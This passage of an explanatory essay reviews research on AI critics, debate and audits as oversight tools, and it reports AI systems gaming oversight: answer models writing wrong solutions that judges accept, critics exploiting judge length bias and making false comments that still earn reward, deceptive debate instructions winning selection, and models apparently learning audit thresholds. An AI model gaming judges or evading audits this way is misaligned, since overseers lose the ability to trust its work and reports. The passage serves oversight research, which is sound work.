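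That study used programming problems and abstract grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A strong model proposed an answer, and a critic stated whether it agreed and argued for its view. Because the critic could agree, it never had to invent an objection to a sound answer. A weaker AI judge, which could see the problem and the answer, then decided whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy condition, the strong model defended its answer without a critic.

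The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, raising macro-F1, a score that weights correct and incorrect answers equally, by 7 to 16 points. The other two pairings showed no effect. Where the critic helped, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. An accurate critic has the same effect in the earlier example with 100 answers. However, nobody had trained these critics to persuade, and when they were wrong, they had mostly endorsed a bad answer.

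In the pairings that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. Neither was true in the other two pairings. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. When there was a critic, the judge summarized its opinion instead of testing it.

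The earlier model of checking assumed that the chance of a check, c, was fixed for each rater. A critic gives the rater comments to check, but if its presence also lowers c, it raises the expected reward for false comments. Only AI judges showed this drop in checking here, though people in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments also relied on advice when they would otherwise have admitted ignorance.

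In the three pairings that improved, the judge reached the same verdict with or without rebuttals in 94 to 99% of cases. The researchers compared the accuracy of the resulting labels but did not train a model on them, so they could not tell whether rebuttals are useful during training.

### The last word and the more forceful speaker

In an ordinary critique, the critic speaks last, which the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest is an advantage. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings. Simultaneous speeches, in which neither side sees the other's current argument, avoid this problem. A critic has to see the answer before criticising it, but both sides could then give short final statements simultaneously.

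These experiments mainly tested whether lies are harder to defend. The questions had no correct answers, so Carro and colleagues counted an argument as a lie if it contradicted the debater's own belief, meaning the position the model chose consistently when asked repeatedly and in different words. All four models won more often when they defended the position they held, which the researchers take as support for the assumption behind debate.

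Debaters could also win more often on the side they believe because the judge shares their opinions, even if their arguments for that side are no better. Models trained on similar text may have similar opinions, and the judge favoured the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were debating. When GPT-5 compared single arguments directly, it rated those that models made against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that insincere arguments are weaker, but it fits a judge that already leaned towards the side the models believed.

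The assumption also depends on an opponent who tries as hard as the liar. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) sets up an unequal contest, in which one model gives a short, neutral explanation of the correct answer, another argues for a known falsehood with emotion and no hint of doubt, and an AI judge picks between them. A win for the false answer therefore reflects the unequal effort as well as the judge's weakness. But the imbalance is realistic for critics, because developers may train a critic to convince raters without training the answer model to defend its answers.

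Discussion can also make a judge less consistent even when no one is lying. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had several copies of one model, in roles such as critic and scientist, discuss two answers before choosing one. With discussion, the share of a small Qwen model's verdicts that were inconsistent when the answers swapped places rose from 13% to 33% on easy comparisons and from 39% to 65% on hard ones. A larger Qwen model became less consistent on easy comparisons and more consistent on hard ones. Panels of different models that voted without discussion were slightly more consistent than their best member. These results are a reason for caution about adding discussion, but they are not evidence against debate, because consistency is not accuracy and the copies had no opposing interests.

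Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, defend persuasion as a target. They evolved the written instructions that told a model how to debate, leaving its weights unchanged. In each of 20 generations, they kept the better half of the instructions and had a model write variations on them. One run ranked instructions by how often debaters using them won, and the other by how often a pair of debaters led the judge to the correct answer. The drop in accuracy from training to test questions was up to 13.94% smaller with instructions selected for winning, and accuracy on the test questions was at least as high.

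In one run, instructions based on rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. This is only one example, but it raises the question of what further selection would have favoured. Reedi and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.89 between how well instructions did in debates and how accurate the judge was. The correlation includes instructions they deliberately bred to be bad, which makes a high figure easier to obtain. The judge also could not see the text, so winning depended on quoting it well.

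### A critic trained to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic by reinforcement learning to convince a weaker judge. One model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who argued that Alice's solution was wrong. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both texts and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, Alice received 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

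In the comparison run, Alice trained alone. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell because she had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With Bob as critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewarding Alice directly for correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between that result and training Alice alone.

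Part of the stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate when training two players, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems, so after the same number of steps she had had less opportunity to learn how to fool the judge. Comparing models at equal distance from the starting model would separate the effect of slower training from that of the critic.

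In the main version, Bob, the critic, responds to Alice and speaks last, so nobody answers him. His reward depends on the judge's verdict, much as the reward of a critic trained on rater approval depends on the raters. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. The model could already solve well over half of such problems, so many of those wins were probably against correct solutions. As the earlier argument predicted, the pressure on the judge moved from the answer to the critique.

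Limits of 50 to 150 words on each critique, with a penalty for exceeding them, restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think such training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also acknowledge that a short critique may not have room to explain a complicated flaw. A word limit removes one known weakness of one judge, but it would not stop a critic from learning to make short false claims that the judge tends to believe.

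Kenton and colleagues describe two related studies from 2026 that are less encouraging about training the critic. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. The problems were easier, and the starting model could already solve most of them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting the length of its reasoning. Gould and colleagues approximated training with best-of-N and found that adding critiques improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic added little.

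### Letting someone answer the critic

A developer who wants the critic itself to face an opponent could proceed as follows:

1. The answer model answers, and the critic attaches comments to quoted passages.
2. A respondent, either the answer model or a second critic, replies to each comment. It can concede the point or give a reason to reject it, preferably one that the rater can test.
3. The rater reads each comment with its reply and decides whether to uphold it.
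4. The critic gains reward for comments that the rater upholds, and the respondent gains for those that the rater rejects.

A respondent to CriticGPT's comment on the `Crypto` import could point to the package's installation instructions. The rater would then only have to check one page, instead of working out what to look for.

The respondent's incentives depend on which model fills the role and how it is rewarded. If the model that wrote the answer responds, and it is rewarded when the answer passes, it gains by denying every flaw, including real ones. A second critic has no answer to protect, but it has the same incentive if it is rewarded for defeating the first critic's comments. Developers could instead let it agree or disagree with each comment and reward it when the rater reaches the same conclusion. But it would then do best by predicting what the rater will believe, so it would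 again be trained on approval.

The respondent also speaks last. If raters favour the second speaker, as the AI judge did, they will reject too many true comments after reading the replies, which corresponds to moving down the table at the start of this section. Developers can measure this by planting flaws in answers and counting how many true and false comments raters uphold with and without a reply.

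In two of the experiments, rebuttals barely changed the verdicts of AI judges, but those judges were reading finished debates. Rebuttals could also change what critics learn to claim during training. A critic that loses reward whenever a respondent refutes it has a reason to stop making refutable claims, and after enough training there may be few left to correct. Kenton and colleagues found some support for adding rounds during training. When they weakened the judge further, models learned to exploit it sooner, and another round of debate compensated for this.

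The studies described so far have tested only parts of this design with human raters. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, people judged debates between models that were instructed to argue but not trained to win. Arnesen and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues trained their models to win, but with AI judges. The raters who worked with CriticGPT saw a trained critic's comments without any reply. None of these experiments shows how people respond when a trained critic makes a false comment and a trained respondent disputes it.

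Such an experiment would have to check more than the final verdict. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe that oversight research mostly measures whether judges correctly accept or reject a solution, and much less often whether they found the real problem. Their collection of expert-checked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields records what each error is. Some of its arguments about programs reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

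The /safedir function shows why the rater's reason matters as well as the verdict. A rater who rejects the function because they believe the critic's false comment about the two dots is still correct, because the function has another flaw. The critic would be counted as successful in a study of accuracy, and a reward based on the verdict would train it to make the same false comment about the next function, which may be sound.

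## Can the critic be rewarded for something other than approval?

Developers could base a critic's reward on whether its verdict on the answer was right, whether the answer improved after revision, whether an expert upheld the critique, or whether users acted on it. These signals depend less than approval does on how convincing a comment sounds, but each can still reward some false comments. The function below, invented for illustration, should return the median of a list:

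```python
def median(xs):
    xs.sort()
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The median of a list with an even number of entries is the average of the two middle ones, but the function returns the larger of the two. Given [1, 2, 3, 4], it returns 3 instead of 2.5. Suppose a critic misses this and comments that `sort` puts negative numbers in the wrong order, so the programmer should use Python's `statistics.median`. The complaint about `sort` is false, but the critic is right that the function is faulty, and the replacement it suggests works.

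### Verdicts that a program can check

On problems with known answers, the critic can end with a verdict of correct or incorrect, and a program can compare the verdict with the truth. Being persuasive earns no reward, because nobody has to believe the critique. The critic can still earn reward by guessing, since calling every answer wrong scores 70% if 70% of the answers are wrong. Developers can prevent that by balancing the data, but the reward still doesn't depend on the explanation, so the false comment about `sort` earns as much as a correct one with the same verdict.

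Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a weakness in how they trained a model to find errors in mathematical proofs. Experts had scored proofs 0 for fatal errors, 0.5 for minor ones and 1 for a complete argument. The model listed a proof's problems and predicted its score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the experts'. It could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score, even if it had invented the flaws it listed.

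To fix this, they had experts grade the model's analyses on whether the alleged problems existed and justified the score. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and multiplied the first model's reward by the predicted grade. A correct score with a worthless analysis then received no reward. The meta-verifier's average grade for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, so part of the rise could come from the first model learning to exploit the meta-verifier's errors.

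*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) measured how much a model's verdicts alone overstate its ability to check proofs. When a model also had to explain and locate the error as experts did, the share of invalid proofs it handled correctly fell by 12.3 points on average. Training can widen this gap. In case studies from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a judging model's explanations got worse when it was rewarded only for the outcome, and improved when it was also rewarded for the explanation.

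*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) is more optimistic. It rewards only the final verdict, because there are no correct critiques of the individual steps to compare against, and argues that this also trains the critiques of those steps. That should discourage false criticisms that lead to a wrong verdict, but not ones like the comment about `sort`, which leads to a right verdict.

Developers could also require evidence. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts a critique as valid only if it comes with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a verifier upholds within a fixed budget. The list [1, 2, 3, 4] is a witness against the median function. The verifier still has to check that the witness supports the stated complaint. A critic could back its claim about negative numbers with [−4, −3, −2, −1], for which the function returns −2 instead of −2.5. But the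 function fails on this list only because it has an even number of entries.

### Whether the answer improves

A critic can also earn its reward when the answer model revises its answer and gets it right. *Critique-RL* tested rewards of this kind on mathematics problems with known answers. A fixed model, called the actor, wrote an answer. The critic judged it and suggested changes, the actor revised it, and training updated only the critic. The researchers first tried three rewards:

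- The refinement reward was 1 if the revised answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.
- The improvement reward was the correctness of the revised answer minus that of the original.
- The correction reward was 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer was wrong.

The refinement and improvement rewards made the critic too cautious. The actor changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but did not fix many more wrong answers. These two rewards probably had similar effects because, for any given answer, they differ only by an amount the critic cannot change. The correction reward made the critic too aggressive, so the actor fixed more wrong answers but kept changing right answers to wrong ones.

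An example with invented numbers shows why the correction reward encourages objections. Suppose an objection leads the actor to fix 30% of wrong answers and spoil 30% of right ones. Under the refinement reward, objecting raises the critic's expected reward only if the answer is more likely wrong than right. Under the correction reward, the critic loses only 0.2 points for spoiling a right answer, so objecting raises its expected reward even when the answer has an 80% chance of being right.

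With all three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind. The researchers therefore combined revision with a direct reward for the verdict:

1. They fine-tuned the critic on model-written critiques, selected according to whether the revised answer was correct.
2. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the critic earned 1 point when its verdict on the original answer was right. A penalty discouraged it from drifting far from its starting point.
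3. In the second stage, it earned the refinement reward plus a weighted verdict reward, with a penalty for drifting from the critic that the first stage had produced.

The verdict reward discourages the critic from approving or rejecting everything, and the refinement reward encourages it to make suggestions the actor can use. The table shows results for a critic and an actor with 7 billion parameters each on two sets of mathematics problems.

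| | MATH: final answers right | MATH: verdicts right | GSM8K: final answers right | GSM8K: verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – |
| Fine-tuned critic | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% |
| Best critic rewarded only for revisions | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% |

The actor without a critic made only one attempt, so some of Critique-RL's gain over it could come from trying again. The comparison with the other critics is fairer, and Critique-RL leads them by a clear margin. With a smaller critic, removing both the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage lowered accuracy on MATH from 48.6% to 47.3%, and the share of correct verdicts from 82.8% to 77.7%.

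The skill carried over only partly to harder problems. On TheoremQA, which draws on university mathematics, physics and finance, a stronger actor was right 21.6% of the time. Critique-RL's verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, compared with 24.4% for the fine-tuned critic, but calling every answer wrong would have been right 78.4% of the time. Final answers were almost equally accurate with either critic (30.4% and 29.8%).

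A revision reward can give the critic credit for the actor's own work. GPT-4o, given the correct solutions, rated 93.3% of the 600 critiques mentioned earlier as high quality. The other 40 or so would also have earned the full refinement reward, because all 600 were followed by a successful revision.

To discourage harmful advice, *ReCrit* (2026) gives its largest penalty when a right answer becomes wrong and its largest reward when a wrong answer becomes right. Keeping a right answer earns a smaller reward, and staying wrong brings only a small penalty, so that the model does not learn to change answers blindly. This reflects the harm a critic can do better than giving every wrong revision a reward of zero, but it still requires knowing which answers are right.

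Many tasks have no such answer key. For news summaries, *Critique-RL* used a reward model's score in place of correctness, both to train the critic and to measure improvement. The critic therefore learned to raise the predicted approval of the revised summary. It could be rewarded for suggesting changes that make a summary look better without making it more accurate.

### Weak critics for stronger models

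Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, used revision to select critiques rather than to train the critic. They wanted to know whether a weak model could guide a stronger one by pointing out a direction for revision, without having to solve the problem itself. Their method repeats these steps:

1. The strong model writes several answers to each question, and the weak model criticizes each answer.
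2. The strong model revises its answers after reading the critiques.
3. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique meets a rubric for being relevant and useful.
4. They train the strong model, without the critique, to imitate the predictions it makes when it has the critique.

The method includes a rubric because the strong model may revise an answer correctly without help from the critique. A false complaint about a correct answer also passes the correctness check if the strong model ignores it. Only the rubric can then exclude the complaint, but a false complaint can still seem relevant and useful. The check also requires correct answers, which supervisors may be unable to supply for the tasks the method is meant for.

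Training raised the strong model's average accuracy from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On 121 science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%. Jin and colleagues think weak critiques gave a noisier signal on scientific reasoning, where every step has to be right.

Before this training, Jin and colleagues tested how much the quality of critiques matters. The table shows the share of problems that the strong model solved at least once. For "harmful" critiques, they chose ones that had led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one, when they could. They used the same harmful critique in all 16 attempts at a problem.

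| | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 answers, no critique | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| 8 answers, each criticized and revised | 86.4% | 88.1% |
| 16 answers, each criticized and revised | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| 16 answers, each revised with a harmful critique | 83.3% | 88.0% |

Eight answers and eight revisions require as many outputs from the strong model as 16 answers, so the extra outputs do not explain the benefit of revising. But on IFEval, results were much better after even harmful critiques than with no critique. The experiment did not include revision without a critique, so much of the improvement may come from letting the model reread its answer. If so, a critic rewarded for such improvements could be rewarded for almost any comment.

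### Expert checks on a random sample

An expert with enough time could judge directly whether a comment is correct, but not for every comment in training. Trębacz, who built OpenAI's code reviewer with colleagues, recalled in a talk about it that she first thought some of its comments on her own code were wrong. She discovered that the reviewer was right only after an hour of investigation. At an hour per comment, checking 5% of 100,000 comments would take 5,000 hours.

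Such partial checking has long been a way to pay people for honest evaluations. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) contrasts spot-checking, which compares a small fraction of someone's reports with the truth, with peer prediction, which compares them with other people's reports. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) calculates how often spot checks are needed to make honest reporting the best strategy whatever others do. It finds that, under broad conditions, adding peer prediction does not reduce the checking required. By analogy, this is another reason not to replace expert checks of critiques with agreement between raters.

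To see how audits could change a critic's best policy, suppose that an unaudited comment earns 0.5 points on average, whether or not it is true, and silence earns nothing. An expert audits a fraction q of comments at random. An audited comment earns 1 point if it is true and loses F points if it is false. A comment with probability p of being true then earns on average

0.5(1 − q) + q(p − F(1 − p))

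Without audits, the critic should make every comment it can. The table shows how likely a comment must be to be true for the critic to do better by making it than by staying silent.

| Share of comments audited | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | always worth making | always worth making | 50% |
| 20% | 0% | 50% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 93% |

When experts audit 5% of comments, a penalty of 5 points is too small to deter even a comment that is certainly false. A penalty of 20 raises the threshold for commenting to a 50% chance of being right. Auditing half of all comments achieves the same threshold with a penalty of 2. But if audits are so strict that the threshold is 93%, the critic should stay silent about a serious flaw even when it has a 90% chance of being right.

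The three combinations with a 50% threshold have the same expected penalty for a false comment, qF = 1. But Wang and colleagues found that frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones, partly because rare audits gave a noisier signal. They used 512 responses per training step, so a 2% audit rate covered about ten of them and a 20% rate about a hundred.

They also compared random audits with audits targeted at responses that two reward models scored very differently. Both kinds improved the model by about the same amount per audit. The targeted audits were meant to cover 5% of responses but grew to cover 8.2% as the model changed. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit, possibly because the model had begun to learn where that threshold was. This excess was not clearly larger than under random audits, so it may be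 noise. Random audits have no such threshold to exploit, which is a good reason to prefer them.

Wang and colleagues used larger reward models to audit models that wrote answers rather than critiques. No published study appears to have varied how often experts audited critics during training and then checked whether the critics' comments were true.

Audits of a critic's comments also cannot catch flaws it omits. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses the same problem in models that report which factors influenced their answers. If auditors concentrate on the factors a model claims are important, the model can avoid audits by claiming that no factor is important. The remedy is to check factors at some minimum rate, regardless of what the model reports. For a critic, experts would have to review some answers independently and penalize the critic for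 flaws it left out.

Auditors need incentives too. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a solver that can gain by giving a persuasive wrong answer and an auditor that bears a cost for each check. In their model, the solver is indifferent between honesty and misconduct when the chance of an audit equals

gain from misconduct / (reward for passing − reward when caught)

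With a gain of 0.5 and a difference of 5 between the rewards, that chance is 10%. But once misconduct becomes rare, auditing brings the auditor little reward, and if it audits less, misconduct becomes advantageous again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust both models' rewards during training, which reduced hallucinations in programming tasks by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. Human experts might also grow careless after checking hundreds of sound comments, and developers could test for this by adding some false comments to the sample.

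An audit is only as accurate as the expert's judgment. If experts share a misconception with ordinary raters, the critic can still earn points by appealing to it, and a large penalty will also apply to true comments that the experts wrongly reject.

### What programmers do with the comments

When a critic is in everyday use, whether people act on its comments provides another signal. OpenAI's code reviewer produces this signal on a large scale. Trębacz and colleagues trained GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which also write code, to review code as a dedicated task. They do not describe the exact reward, but they say they aimed for fewer false and unimportant comments.

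People evaluated the specially trained reviewer by judging its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, working only from the changed lines, found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. The trained reviewer made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. This evidence depends on difficult human judgments, and Trębacz said in her talk that even very experienced engineers struggled to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct.

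The team put precision before recall because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They wanted comments that maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose that catching a bug now saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. If catching the flaw would save only 10 minutes, a comment that is certain to be correct just breaks even, and a correct nitpick that saves less than that has negative value.

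When automated checks supply the rewards for training a model to write code, Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite priority, which is to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept more false alarms. They also warn that a model trained too hard against such checks may become overly cautious or stylized.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day (a pull request is a proposed change to a program). The team published these figures in December:

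| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Comments within OpenAI that authors addressed by changing the code | 52.7% |
| Comments on code written entirely by Codex that led to a change | 46% |
| Comments on human-written code that led to a change | 53% |
| Reactions to comments that were positive | over 80% |

Acting on a comment is better evidence of its quality than liking it. A positive reaction takes one click, and only people who choose to react are counted. Changing the code usually takes some effort, and the code's author knows what it is for and will have to keep working with the result. A comment that sounds clever but makes no sense to the author is therefore less likely to lead to a change.

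A change still does not prove that the flaw was real. If a comment warns of a division by zero that cannot happen, the author might need twenty minutes to rule it out but only one to add a harmless check. OpenAI notes that Codex often helps authors make the changes, which makes complying even easier. A critic trained to maximize code changes could learn to make false complaints with easy fixes. It could also learn to leave out real design flaws that would take a week to repair, since authors might postpone the work or ignore the comment.

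Developers could strengthen the signal by checking whether a test for the flaw fails before the change and passes after it, or whether the merged code later needs a bug fix. Trębacz and colleagues say they have seen fewer such follow-up fixes, but they give no figures or comparison group. Trębacz also suggested using deployment outcomes as a further training signal, and acknowledged the risk of favouring what is measurable over what matters most.

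The team calls over-reliance "a serious risk", because programmers could start to treat a review without complaints as a guarantee that the code is safe. Trębacz said in the talk that the team was already starting to see this, although missed problems were not yet a prominent issue. The same model writes and reviews much of the code, so it may learn to write code that its own reviews do not flag. Over-reliance would also make code changes weaker evidence that comments are accurate. If programmers act on comments without checking them, the share of comments that lead to changes will rise even if the comments become no more accurate.
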